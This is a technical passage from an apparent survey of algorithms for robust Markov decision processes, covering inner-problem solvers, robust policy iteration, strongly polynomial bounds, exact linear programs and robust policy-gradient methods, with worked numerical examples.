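Sorting also works for L∞ balls, which are interval sets where no single probability may change by more than δ. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, describe a method by Behzadian and coauthors that keeps one pointer at each end of the sorted list of states. It moves as much probability as it can from the best state to the worst. When either state reaches its limit, its pointer moves inwards to the next state, and the method stops when the pointers meet.

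Suppose four next states are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, each with nominal probability 0.25, and δ = 0.1. The first transfer moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which puts both at their limits. The second moves 0.1 from the state worth 8 to the state worth 2. The expected value falls from 5 to 3.4. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows only 0.1 to move in total, so the minimum expected value is 4.

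Weighted L1 balls are harder because some changes use up more of the radius than others. In the previous section's example, the three next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If changes to the best state's probability count three times as much as changes to the others, moving probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 10/4 = 2.5 per unit of radius, while moving it from the middle state to the worst lowers it by 6/2 = 3. Nature therefore takes probability from the middle state first. With a radius of 0.2, it can move 0.1, which lowers the expected value to 6.2. Without the weights, it would move 0.1 from the best state instead, and the expected value would fall to 5.8.

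Ho and colleagues solve the weighted problem with a homotopy method. It starts at radius zero, where the worst distribution is the nominal one, and follows the worst distribution as the radius grows. The distribution moves in a straight line between a finite number of turning points. A greedy rule that never revises earlier transfers would sometimes fail, because the worst distribution may first shift probability to a fairly bad state where changes use little of the radius, then move that probability to a worse state where changes use more, once the radius is large enough.

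The 2020 paper describes this method's running time as quasi-linear, meaning linear apart from logarithmic factors. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026), by the same three researchers, gives the earlier bound for weighted L1 sets as AS³ log S per sweep, which is larger than quasi-linear by a factor of S. The 2026 paper removes this extra factor.

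### How much nature must spend to reach a given value

With an s-rectangular set, a general solver must solve for all AS unknown probabilities in a state together, because the actions share one budget. According to the 2026 paper, interior-point methods, the standard choice for such problems, take on the order of A³S³ operations per state in practice, so a sweep over the 1,000 states in the example takes at least 10¹² operations.

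Bisection, or repeated halving of an interval, avoids this. For a given target value β, the algorithm calculates the smallest deviation that brings each action's expected value down to β:

$$c_a(\beta)=\min_{P}\Big\{d_a(P,\hat P_a)\;:\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,b_a(s')\le\beta\Big\},\qquad b_a(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s').$$

Here $d_a$ measures the distance from the nominal distribution. The state's robust value is at most β exactly when the smallest distances needed to bring each action's value to β or below sum to no more than nature's budget.

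We can test the search on the two actions from the previous section. The first has an expected next value of 6.8, which falls by 10 for each unit of probability that nature moves. The second always leads to a state worth 6, and its value falls by 6 per unit. Nature has a total variation budget of 0.2, and the search starts with the interval from 0 to 6.8.

| Target β | Cost for action 1 | Cost for action 2 | Total | Within the budget of 0.2? |
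|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.340 | 0.433 | 0.773 | No |
| 5.1 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.320 | No |
| 5.95 | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.093 | Yes |
| 5.525 | 0.128 | 0.079 | 0.207 | No |

After four steps, the value must lie between 5.525 and 5.95. Ten steps are enough to find it, 5.55, to within 0.01. The costs also determine the planner's best mix, which gives the two actions probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625 (the ratio 1/10 to 1/6), so that nature does equal damage wherever it spends its budget.

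In 2020, Ho and colleagues combined bisection with the homotopy method, which finds in a single run how far the distribution must move to reach any target. The 2026 paper calculates each of these distances as a projection, by searching for the nearest distribution that meets a condition, and develops a fast algorithm for each type of set. For weighted L1 sets, the dual of the projection has one unknown and a piecewise linear objective with at most 2S − 3 corners, so the algorithm can sort the corners and check them in turn.

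| s-rectangular set | One projection | One sweep | With 1,000 states and 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | S log S | AS² log S | 10⁸ |
| Weighted L2 | S² | AS³ | 10¹⁰ |
| KL | S log A | AS² log A | 3 × 10⁷ |
| KL with the distributions reversed | S log A | AS² log A | 3 × 10⁷ |

These counts leave out a factor that grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The last row covers the likelihood regions described earlier.

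For the two KL sets, the algorithm can only approximate the projection, so it returns a lower and an upper bound on each cost. These bounds must differ by at most εκ/(2AR̄ + Aε) to keep the sweep's error within ε, where A is the number of actions, R̄ the highest possible return and κ the budget. With ten actions, a highest return of 10, a budget of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the largest allowed gap is about 0.000025. A smaller budget requires tighter bounds, because the same error in a cost is a larger share of the budget.

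The method works only when the budget is a sum of separate deviations, one per action. It doesn't cover ellipsoids that couple the errors of different actions, or the factor models discussed earlier.

In experiments, the 2020 methods were many orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration with a linear-programming solver. Ho and colleagues report in 2026 that their newer algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary value iteration. The operation counts make these gains plausible, since a general solver doesn't exploit the structure of the inner problem.

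First-order methods save work by avoiding exact inner solutions in the early sweeps, when the values those solutions rely on are still far from correct. Grand-Clément and Kroer (2021) make small gradient-like adjustments to the policy and the kernel, update the values approximately, and continue from where they left off. For L2 and KL sets, their method was faster than robust value iteration with commercial solvers.

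### Replacing the uncertainty set with a penalty

Another approach removes the inner search altogether. Suppose that nature may add any vector x of length at most δ to the nominal distribution, even if the result is no longer a probability distribution. The worst x points directly away from the values, so

$$\min_{\lVert x\rVert_2\le\delta}\;(\hat P+x)\cdot v\;=\;\hat P\cdot v-\delta\,\lVert v\rVert_2 .$$

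The robust update is then the ordinary update minus a penalty, or regulariser. The planner calculates the length of v once per sweep, which takes about S operations, and uses it for every state-action pair. If all the actions in a state share δ, the penalty becomes δ‖φ‖₂‖v‖₂, where φ contains the action probabilities. This penalises both large values and policies that concentrate on one action. With ten actions, ‖φ‖₂ is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and 0.32 if it chooses uniformly. Derman and colleagues (2021) call such problems "twice regularised" and use the equivalence to solve s-rectangular problems in almost the same time as ordinary ones.

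However, as Ho and colleagues point out, nature's vectors may have negative entries or fail to sum to one, which can make the policy too cautious. Suppose the three states worth 10, 6 and 0 are the only ones, and let δ = 0.1. The penalty lowers the expected value from 6.8 to 5.63, which corresponds to the vector (0.414, 0.249, 0.2). This vector sums to only 0.86, as if the process stopped with no further reward about one time in seven. The worst true probability distribution within the same distance is (0.434, 0.291, 0.275), which has an expected value of 6.09.

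With the penalty, adding the same constant to every reward can also change which policy looks best. If every value rises by 5, the worst case over true distributions also rises by 5, but the penalised value rises by only 4.24.

A further restriction is that δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√S. If two value functions differ by at most d in every state, their lengths can differ by up to d√S. The argument used for the ordinary update then gives a contraction factor of γ(1 + δ√S), which is below one only if

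$$\delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt S}.$$

For 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, the L2 radius δ must be below 0.0035, which allows only about 0.25% of the probability to move from one state to another. The projection algorithms have no such limit, so the penalty is mainly useful for protecting against very small errors.

### Policy iteration and its robust versions

Faster sweeps help less when γ is close to 1, because value iteration then needs many of them. Policy iteration usually takes fewer rounds. It calculates the exact value of every state under the current policy, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In an ordinary problem, calculating the values means solving S linear equations, which takes about S³ operations. In the example with 1,000 states, this is the same number of operations as 100 ordinary sweeps.

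The robust version requires finding the worst kernel for each policy. Policy iteration can do this too, by solving the linear equations for the current kernel, switching to the worst distribution in each state, and repeating.

The three-state example from the first section shows both levels. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each action. Action 1 leads to the good state with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and action 2 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. The planner starts with action 2, whose nominal probability of 0.4 makes the start state worth 1.89. Since the good state is worth more than the bad one, nature lowers the probability to 0.1, and the value falls to 0.47. Another round changes nothing, so 0.47 is the robust value of this policy. The planner then switches to action 1, which reaches the good state with probability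 at least 0.3. The second evaluation gives 1.42, and neither side can improve on its choice. Value iteration would need about 50 sweeps to guarantee an error below 0.01.

According to the 2020 paper, earlier implementations of robust policy iteration solved a large linear program at every evaluation, which restricted them to small problems. For non-robust problems, the usual way to shorten evaluation is modified policy iteration, which stops each evaluation after a few sweeps. This is harder in robust problems because the planner raises the values and nature lowers them, so if both act on inaccurate values, they can undo each other's progress indefinitely. Condon showed in 1993 that several natural variants loop on some inputs. Kaufman and Schaefer later questioned the convergence guarantees of the methods that Satia and Lave, and White and Eldeib, had proposed.

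Kaufman and Schaefer's method (2013) was apparently the first with a proof of convergence, but it covers only (s,a)-rectangular sets. Partial policy iteration, which Ho and colleagues introduced in 2020, also covers s-rectangular sets. Both methods evaluate each policy only approximately, but partial policy iteration allows any suitable evaluation method, including policy iteration over nature's choices. Its error is guaranteed to shrink by a factor of γ per round, as in value iteration.

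Most of the time saved comes from replacing slow steps with fast ones. In the example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full robust sweep solves 10,000 inner problems, while a sweep that evaluates one deterministic policy solves 1,000. If nature's kernel also stays fixed for a while, a sweep solves none and takes a million operations. In the experiments, partial policy iteration was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration.

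### Exact solutions in a bounded number of operations

All the methods above can quickly find a policy close to the best. Finding the exact optimum is of more theoretical than practical interest. Still, a guarantee of being within 0.01 of the optimal value is of little use if that value is only 0.001, and Asadi and colleagues point out that guaranteeing a fixed percentage of the optimum is harder than guaranteeing a fixed distance from it.

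An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, including the digits of every number. It is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states, actions and constraints, not on the number of digits in the probabilities. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary problems when the discount factor is fixed.

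Asadi and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets at a fixed discount. Researchers had thought this followed from earlier work on turn-based stochastic games, but Asadi and colleagues found a gap in that argument. The translation into a game gives nature one move for each corner of its uncertainty set, and an L∞ ball can have exponentially many corners. Their direct proof includes a combinatorial lemma about sums of numbers. Aletheia, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, later independently found a stronger version of the theorem behind that lemma. Zhong and Ye credit Asadi and colleagues with a second 2026 result that covers L1 sets.

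Zhong and Ye's proof begins by counting the planner's updates. The gap of an action is the robust value lost by taking it once and then acting optimally. If a policy uses an action with gap g in some state, its value in that state is at least g below the optimum. If g is the largest gap among the policy's actions, its value is at most g/(1 − γ) below the optimum in every state.

Each update multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ. After T updates, where T is the smallest number with γᵀ < (1 − γ)/2, the largest shortfall is below g/2, and the policy never uses the action with gap g again. Every T updates therefore permanently eliminate at least one action. Each state has at least one optimal action, so at most S(A − 1) actions can be eliminated. For γ = 0.9, T is 29, so the example with 1,000 states and 10 actions takes at most 261,000 updates.

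The proof must also bound how long nature takes to evaluate each policy, which is harder because nature chooses from infinitely many distributions. The bound uses the same fact as the sorting algorithms, that for unweighted L1 and interval sets the worst distribution depends only on the ranking of the next states by value. So nature's choice can be wrong only if some pair of states is in the wrong order, and the proof bounds the remaining error in terms of how much the true values of such pairs differ.

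Zhong and Ye prove that the differences between S numbers fall into at most 2S − 3 ranges of the form 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. For example, the differences between 10, 6 and 0 are 4, 6 and 10, which fall into two ranges. Every T steps, nature leaves at least one range for good, so it finds the worst kernel after at most about (2S − 3)T steps.

For weighted L1 and Wasserstein sets, the ranking alone doesn't determine the worst distribution. Zhong and Ye also obtain strongly polynomial bounds for these sets, but they are looser. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds for the example with 1,000 states are about 10¹⁶ operations for ordinary L1 sets and 10²⁵ for weighted ones. Value iteration with sorting gets within 0.01 of the optimal value in 70 sweeps, which take fewer than a billion operations. The bounds show that the number of operations needn't grow with the number of digits in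 the input, but they are far too loose to predict actual running times.

### An exact linear program

An ordinary decision process has a simple linear program. It minimises the sum of the values, subject to

$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat P_{s,a}\cdot v\qquad\text{for every state and action.}$$

In the robust problem, this inequality only has to hold for the worst distribution, so P becomes an unknown as well. P · v is then a product of two unknowns, and the problem is no longer linear. Reversing the inequality doesn't help, because the reversed constraint has to hold for at least one action in each state, and the set of solutions can be disconnected.

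Zhong and Ye get around this by writing an entire run of robust policy iteration as one linear program. Each round has its own variables for the values, nature's dual variables and the chosen actions. The objective weights earlier rounds so heavily that no gain in a later round can compensate for an error in an earlier one. Solving the program therefore carries out the rounds in order, and the final variables give the optimal values and every optimal stationary policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik had found a convex formulation, but it approximated the robust problem and needed exponentially large coefficients.

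The new program covers all polyhedral (s,a)-rectangular sets, meaning those defined by finitely many linear inequalities. These include L1, interval and Wasserstein sets, White and Eldeib's sets from 1994, and sets that bound the averages of test functions. KL and L2 balls are not polyhedral. Rewards may also be uncertain and may depend on the transition probabilities.

The program's size is polynomial for a fixed discount factor, but far too large for practical use. For L1 balls with 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, Zhong and Ye's formula allows for about 50 trillion variables.

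Conversely, any linear program with a bounded feasible set can be written as a robust problem with one state and one action. The reward is half the linear program's objective, nature chooses any feasible solution, and γ = ½. Because the process never leaves its state, its value is twice the reward, which equals the objective, so minimizing the value solves the linear program. Zhong and Ye concluded in October 2026 that a strongly polynomial method for all polyhedral robust problems would also give one for linear programming. Whether such a method exists for linear programming was then a famous open problem.

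OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Earlier polynomial methods could need more operations when the input numbers had more digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

Together, the two results imply that every polyhedral (s,a)-rectangular problem has a strongly polynomial algorithm when the discount factor is fixed. Constructing Zhong and Ye's program takes a strongly polynomial number of operations, and the new algorithm can then solve it. This is an inference, because Zhong and Ye stated only the conditional version, before the new algorithm existed, and Kalai and Huiberts don't discuss robust decision processes. It settles a theoretical question, but the program is too large for this to be a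 faster way to solve actual problems.

### When the discount factor varies or the optimum is irrational

These bounds hold for constant γ and grow quickly as γ approaches 1. The number T in the elimination argument is 29 for γ = 0.9, 528 for 0.99 and 7,598 for 0.999. Each extra 9 in γ adds one digit to the input but multiplies T by more than ten, so the bounds are not polynomial when γ is part of the input. In that case, policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds even for ordinary problems, although linear programming still solves those in polynomial time.

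For robust problems, Zhong and Ye show that a polynomial-size exact linear program with γ as part of the input would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, provided that the program is quick to construct and its solution is easy to read off. In a parity game, two players move a token around a graph forever, and the numbers on the vertices it keeps revisiting determine the winner. When Zhong and Ye wrote, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for these games.

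That obstacle is probably gone too. Kalai also lists a new polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games with perfect information, and there are standard ways to turn parity games into games of this kind. But that algorithm doesn't solve the robust problem with a variable discount factor, because nature's uncertainty set can have exponentially many corners, whereas the description of an ordinary game lists each player's moves.

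No exact linear program of this kind exists for s-rectangular sets. A linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational optimal solution if it has an optimum, but Zhong and Ye show that an s-rectangular problem with rational inputs can have an irrational optimal value and an irrational unique optimal policy, as in Grand-Clément's example. Bisection can still approximate these numbers closely, and each further decimal digit takes three or four more halvings.

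## Policy-gradient methods with a worst-case step

The algorithms in the previous section store a value for every state. Policy-gradient methods instead represent the policy with parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and adjust them in small steps to raise the return. This makes them a common choice for large problems. Robust versions add a worst-case step, which finds a kernel under which the current policy performs poorly before updating the policy.

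### The gradient of the robust return

Let J(π, P) be the return of policy π under kernel P. If the adjustable numbers are the action probabilities themselves, the ordinary gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J(\pi,P)}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the process spends in state s, and Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a there and following the policy afterwards.

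The robust return is $\Phi(\pi)=\min_{P}J(\pi,P)$. To differentiate it, a robust method finds the worst kernel for the current policy, holds that kernel fixed and applies the formula above. This gives the correct gradient wherever Φ has one, even though the worst kernel changes with the policy. No policy's robust return exceeds its return under the fixed kernel, and the two returns are equal at the current policy. Their difference is therefore smallest at that policy, so their gradients there are equal.

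The state-visitation distribution d and the action values Q in the policy gradient must both be computed under the worst-case transition kernel. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier heuristic that substituted only the robust values into the ordinary policy-gradient formula. Its updates were not gradients of the robust return, and it had no convergence guarantee.

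Φ doesn't have a gradient everywhere. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9 and p between 0.3 and 0.9, let x be the probability of taking action 1. Above x = ½ the worst p is 0.3, and Φ falls by 1.89 per unit of x. Below ½ the worst p is 0.9, and Φ rises by 3.79 per unit. The best policy, the coin toss (x = ½), is therefore at a sharp peak of Φ. Gradient ascent from x = 0.7 with a step size of 0.05 goes to 0.61, 0.51 and 0.42, then repeats these three values forever. A smaller step size narrows the cycle but doesn't end it.

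Φ isn't concave either, and neither is the ordinary return. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 1 only if it takes the right action in both of two successive states, which it does with probabilities x and y. Without discounting, its return is xy. The return halfway between the policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) is ¼, less than the average of their returns, ½. The gradient is zero at (0, 0), because raising only one probability leaves the return at zero, so gradient ascent that starts at this worst policy never leaves it.

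Convergence proofs exclude this trap by requiring every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. A policy at which the gradient is almost zero is then almost optimal, a property called gradient dominance. The bounds contain a factor D, the largest ratio between a state's share of visits and its starting probability, so they get worse if the process rarely starts in a state it visits often.

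### Solving nature's problem before each policy step

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, use two nested loops. Each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Fix the policy and search for a kernel whose return is within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of the worst.
2. Compute the gradient of the ordinary return under that kernel.
3. Move the policy one step along the gradient, then replace the result by the nearest valid set of action probabilities.
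4. Multiply the tolerance by γ or less and start again.

At the end, the method keeps the policy with the best approximate worst-case return. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the number of rounds T needed to get within ε of the best robust return is of order ε⁻⁴, so halving ε multiplies T by 16. The theorem holds for any compact uncertainty set but only for policies stored as tables, and it assumes a worst-case solver for the first step.

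In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) object that the proof also implicitly assumes that each policy has only finitely many worst-case kernels. The coin toss in the three-state example has infinitely many, because its return is the same for every p. Their method reaches the same ε⁻⁴ rate without this assumption.

The constants in Wang, Ho and Petrik's formula are so large that, for 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it requires at least 10³⁸ rounds, even with the best possible D and step size.

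In a later paper, *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) claim much faster rates. They replace the policy step with mirror descent, which can measure step length by KL divergence as well as ordinary distance. For policies stored as tables, they state a rate of ε⁻¹ for general sets and log(1/ε) for s-rectangular sets with an exact solver. Both results require the step size to grow by a factor of at least 1/(1 − γ) each round, which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

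The three-state example contradicts both rates. Once the steps are large, the policy jumps to whichever action is better under the current worst kernel, so it alternates between always taking action 1 and always taking action 2. These policies have robust returns of 1.42 and 0.47, and the method never approaches the coin-toss policy, whose robust return is 2.37. The proof of the ε⁻¹ rate replaces each action value with its upper bound in a sum that has both positive and negative terms, so the resulting inequality is false in general. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, jumping to the best action does no harm, because some deterministic policy is optimal. The method then behaves like robust policy iteration, so a logarithmic rate is plausible there.

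The same paper gives a rate of ε⁻¹ for softmax policies, which turn unrestricted numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The method uses a constant step size, so in the example the policy would never settle at the peak. The prescribed step is so small that the remaining error would be well below 0.001, but the theorem states that the error goes to zero, and here it would not.

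### Moving both players at once

In each round, a single-loop method computes the gradient of J with respect to the policy and the kernel, then moves the policy one step up its gradient and the kernel one step down its gradient, without calling a worst-case solver. A round takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradient steps plus a projection onto the uncertainty set.

The players may oscillate around the solution instead of converging to it. In the three-state example, the solution is (x, p) = (½, ½). With steps of 0.05 for both players, the pair spirals away from it, moving 11% further each round, until p reaches the edge of its range. Wang, Ho and Petrik cite such oscillations as a reason to prefer two loops, and say the usual remedy is to let the players move at different speeds. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, Lin and coauthors published the first single-loop method with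 a global guarantee for s-rectangular sets in 2024.

### When the worst kernel has a formula

For some uncertainty sets, a formula gives the worst-case transitions, so no search is needed. The simplest is the contamination set, where a fraction R of all transitions goes to the worst state. Because that state is the same for every action, Wang, Ho and Petrik show that the robust problem equals an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor. When R = 0.1, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 becomes 0.81.

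Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derive the worst kernel for rectangular norm balls. If each state-action pair has its own radius $\beta_{sa}$, it is

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\beta_{sa}\,u .$$

For L2 balls, u is the robust value function minus its average over states, scaled to length 1. For three states whose values are 10, 6 and 0, u is (0.66, 0.09, −0.75). At radius 0.1, the nominal distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.434, 0.291, 0.275), which is the worst distribution found in the previous section. As with the single ball around the whole kernel, all state-action pairs share one direction of change, so the change to the kernel is a rank-one matrix.

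This makes the visit frequencies easy to correct. Let n be the expected discounted numbers of visits to the states under the nominal kernel, $n_u$ the same quantity with u in place of the starting distribution, and β the policy's average radius in each state. Under the worst kernel, the numbers of visits are

$$n-\frac{\gamma\,\langle n,\beta\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle n_u,\beta\rangle}\,n_u .$$

A method that uses robust values with nominal visits omits the second term. Computing this term takes one more visit calculation under the nominal kernel, so a robust gradient takes on the order of S²A log(1/ε) operations, the same order as an ordinary gradient.

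In timing tests with 500 states and 50 actions, a robust gradient took 1.3 times as long as an ordinary one. A version that solved the inner problems by linear programming took 925 times as long for (s,a)-rectangular L1 sets and 5,343 times as long for s-rectangular ones. The sorting methods from the previous section would have been a stronger baseline than linear programming. The tests measured only the time per update, not the number of updates needed to reach a good policy.

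As with the penalty in the previous section, individual probabilities can become negative, though here they still sum to one. For an action that always leads to the middle state, the formula gives (−0.07, 0.99, 0.07) and an expected value of 5.29, compared with 5.58 for the worst valid distribution in the ball. Kumar, Derman and colleagues also have no unbiased way to estimate $n_u$ from samples, because u has negative entries and a simulator can't sample starting states from it. It is an open question whether a similar formula exists for KL balls.

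### Searching for the worst kernel by gradient

For other sets, nature can use gradient steps too. The derivative of the return with respect to a transition probability is

$$\frac{\partial J(\pi,P)}{\partial P(s'\mid s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

At each step, nature lowers the transition probabilities for which the derivative of the return is large, then projects the result back onto the uncertainty set. Wang, Ho and Petrik prove that for convex rectangular sets this search comes within $\epsilon_t$ of the worst-case return in $O(\epsilon_t^{-2})$ steps.

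That rate is a problem when the tolerance shrinks every round. With γ = 0.9, the tolerance after 100 rounds is about 38,000 times smaller than at the start, so the bound on the number of search steps is 1.4 billion times larger. Robust Bellman updates suit this schedule better because each sweep multiplies the error by γ, so each round needs only about one more sweep than the last. Wang, Xu and colleagues report a similar convergence rate for a mirror-ascent version of the search for worst-case dynamics.

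In large problems, the table of transition probabilities has too many entries to update one by one. Wang, Ho and Petrik instead parameterize the probabilities using the exponential weights of the worst-case distribution in a KL uncertainty set, but replace the state values in those weights with a weighted sum of a few features. The algorithm then only has to update one number per state-action pair and one per feature.

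The worst case is harder to compute when the uncertainty set links different states. Li, Kuhn and Sutter want to use such sets because, with enough data, the smallest confidence regions for an estimated kernel are ellipsoids that link all the transition probabilities. Computing the exact worst case over these sets is NP-hard, so they offer two solvers.

The first adds random noise to each of nature's gradient steps so that the search can escape kernels that are only locally worst. It approaches the true worst case on average, but the bound on the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

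The second solver approximates the return by a linear function around the current kernel, finds the kernel in the set that is worst for this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops after O(ε⁻²) steps. For sets that link states, the error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with ε. This term measures how much worse the linear approximation could get if nature could choose separately in every state, and it can make the bound far too pessimistic. In the earlier problem with states A and B, the policy that gambles half the time in B earns ¼ whatever nature does, so any kernel is a worst kernel, yet the term is ½.

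### Two learners that play each other

*Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2024) treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the policy player picks a policy that does well on the sum of the returns under all past kernels, plus a random perturbation. Nature, the other player, then picks the worst kernel for that policy. A player's regret is the average amount by which it did worse than its best fixed choice in hindsight, and the sum of the two regrets bounds the distance from the best robust return. This bound shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻² rounds.

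The result is a series of policies, and the guarantee applies to choosing one of them at random before the process starts. In the three-state example, the series could alternate between "always action 1" and "always action 2". Neither is robust alone, but a random choice between them guarantees 2.37.

The method assumes that two optimisations succeed in each round, and both assumptions are doubtful. Guha proposes projected gradient steps to find the worst-case transition kernel and requires only that the uncertainty set be convex. But finding this kernel is NP-hard for some convex sets, so convexity alone can't guarantee that the steps find it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

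The policy player's problem can also have poor local solutions. Suppose that most runs start in the first of two states. Under one past kernel, taking action 1 in both states leads to a goal worth 1. Under another, taking action 2 in both states reaches that goal half the time. Always taking action 2 earns about ½ in total, and any small change to this policy lowers the total, although always taking action 1 earns about 1. Gradient steps can therefore stop at a policy that is half as good as the best. In Guha's test on a five-by-five grid, the method converged about as fast as the double-loop method of Wang, Ho and Petrik.

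### Continuous time

A robot's joints move continuously, which a model with fixed time steps only approximates. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) model the motion with a differential equation that has a nominal part and an uncertain part, whose parameters nature chooses from a compact set. The objective is the total cost over a fixed period. They compute the gradients for both the policy and nature's parameters, either by tracking how a small change spreads along the path or by solving a second equation backwards in time.

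To get a final policy within ε of the best, the double-loop method needs on the order of log(1/ε) policy steps with an exact solver, or roughly 1/ε samples without one. The proof assumes gradient dominance for both players and that nature's kernels stabilize during training. The second assumption fails in problems like the three-state example, where the worst kernel keeps switching as the policy crosses the peak.

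A single-loop version trains a population of N noisy copies of the parameters. Its error after K steps is roughly proportional to 1/K, and it needs about N²/ε samples, under a further condition that keeps the population from drifting apart. In experiments with dynamics given by neural networks, the continuous-time methods did clearly better than robust methods built for discrete time, which did poorly.

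### What the rates cost in total

Most of these rates count policy steps and leave out the work inside each step.

| Method | Sets | Policy steps | At ε = 0.01, without constants | Work in each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ho and Petrik | Any compact set | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | One solver call |
| Li, Kuhn and Sutter | Convex, may link states | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | One solver call, exponential in the number of parameters |
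| Kumar, Derman and colleagues | Rectangular norm balls | ε⁻⁴, from the first row | 10⁸ | 1.2 to 4.9 ordinary gradients |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | (s,a)-rectangular | log(1/ε) | 5 | One exact solver call |
| Guha | Convex, with both solvers assumed | ε⁻² | 10⁴ | One solver call and one optimisation over all past kernels |
| Veeravalli and colleagues, double loop | Compact parameter sets | log(1/ε) | 5 | One exact solver call |

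Even the methods with logarithmic rates need more computation than those rates suggest. With γ = 0.9, the bound of Wang, Xu and colleagues guarantees at most a 1% reduction in error per step, so guaranteeing a drop from 10 to 0.01 takes about 690 solver calls. In the no-regret method, the policy player's problem grows by one kernel per round. Evaluating each past kernel only once per round takes about 50 million evaluations over 10,000 rounds.

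For a finite problem with a rectangular set and a known nominal kernel, this method takes far more computation than robust value iteration, which finds a policy within 0.01 of the best in at most 98 sweeps when γ = 0.9. A single solver call from scratch can take 70 sweeps to reach the same accuracy, so two policy steps may take more sweeps than solving the whole problem with value iteration. Starting each search from the previous round's values helps, but not enough to offset the 10⁸ rounds.

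These are upper bounds, and the methods do better in practice. On random finite problems, the double-loop method of Wang, Ho and Petrik approached the values found by robust value iteration. Li, Kuhn and Sutter report that gradient search for the worst-case transitions seems to evaluate policies faster than dynamic programming in experiments, although its guaranteed convergence rate is slower.

Gradient methods make more sense when the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different states, because an exact solver may then take exponential time. They also make more sense when there are too many states to list, but the policy is then usually a neural network, and the guarantees for the tabular case no longer apply.

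## Why the cost rises in continuous and high-dimensional control

A robot's state is a list of continuous quantities, such as the angles and speeds of its joints. A grid with only ten values for each of 17 such quantities would have 10¹⁷ cells, so no program can sweep through all the states as robust value iteration does. Programs instead store observed transitions and train a neural network on random batches of them to estimate state values.

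For each transition, an ordinary method only looks up the network's value for the recorded next state, discounts it and adds the reward. A robust method has to solve an inner problem for each transition. A typical run makes a million updates with batches of 256 transitions, which means 256 million inner problems, or about 71 hours at one millisecond each. The finite problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions took at most 98 sweeps at γ = 0.9, or 980,000 inner problems, which would take 16 minutes at the same speed.

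The shortcuts for finite problems don't help much here because there is no list of states to sort or to scan for the lowest value. Old solutions also go out of date, because every update changes the network and with it the worst-case distribution. If the run uses a fixed dataset of a million transitions, it draws each one about 256 times and has to solve a different inner problem each time. Starting from the previous dual variable shortens the search but doesn't remove it.

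If a graphics processor solves a whole batch in parallel in one millisecond, the total time falls from 71 hours to 17 minutes. That speed is realistic for the KL dual, which has one unknown per state-action pair, but less so for the Wasserstein dual, which needs a search over states for every next state. Even the KL dual, though, requires the nominal distribution of next states, and a recorded transition contains only one next state.

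### Why one observed next state is not enough

The KL dual, which maximises $-\beta\ln\mathbb E_{\hat P}[e^{-V/\beta}]-\beta\delta$ over β, contains the logarithm of an expectation under the nominal kernel. If the program replaces that expectation with the value of $e^{-V/\beta}$ at the single recorded next state s′, the expression becomes V(s′) − βδ. Its maximum is V(s′), at β = 0, so the radius δ has no effect and the robust update reduces to the ordinary one. In the earlier example, with next states worth 10, 6 and 0, these estimates average 6.8, the nominal value, while the worst case for a radius of 0.05 is 5.55.

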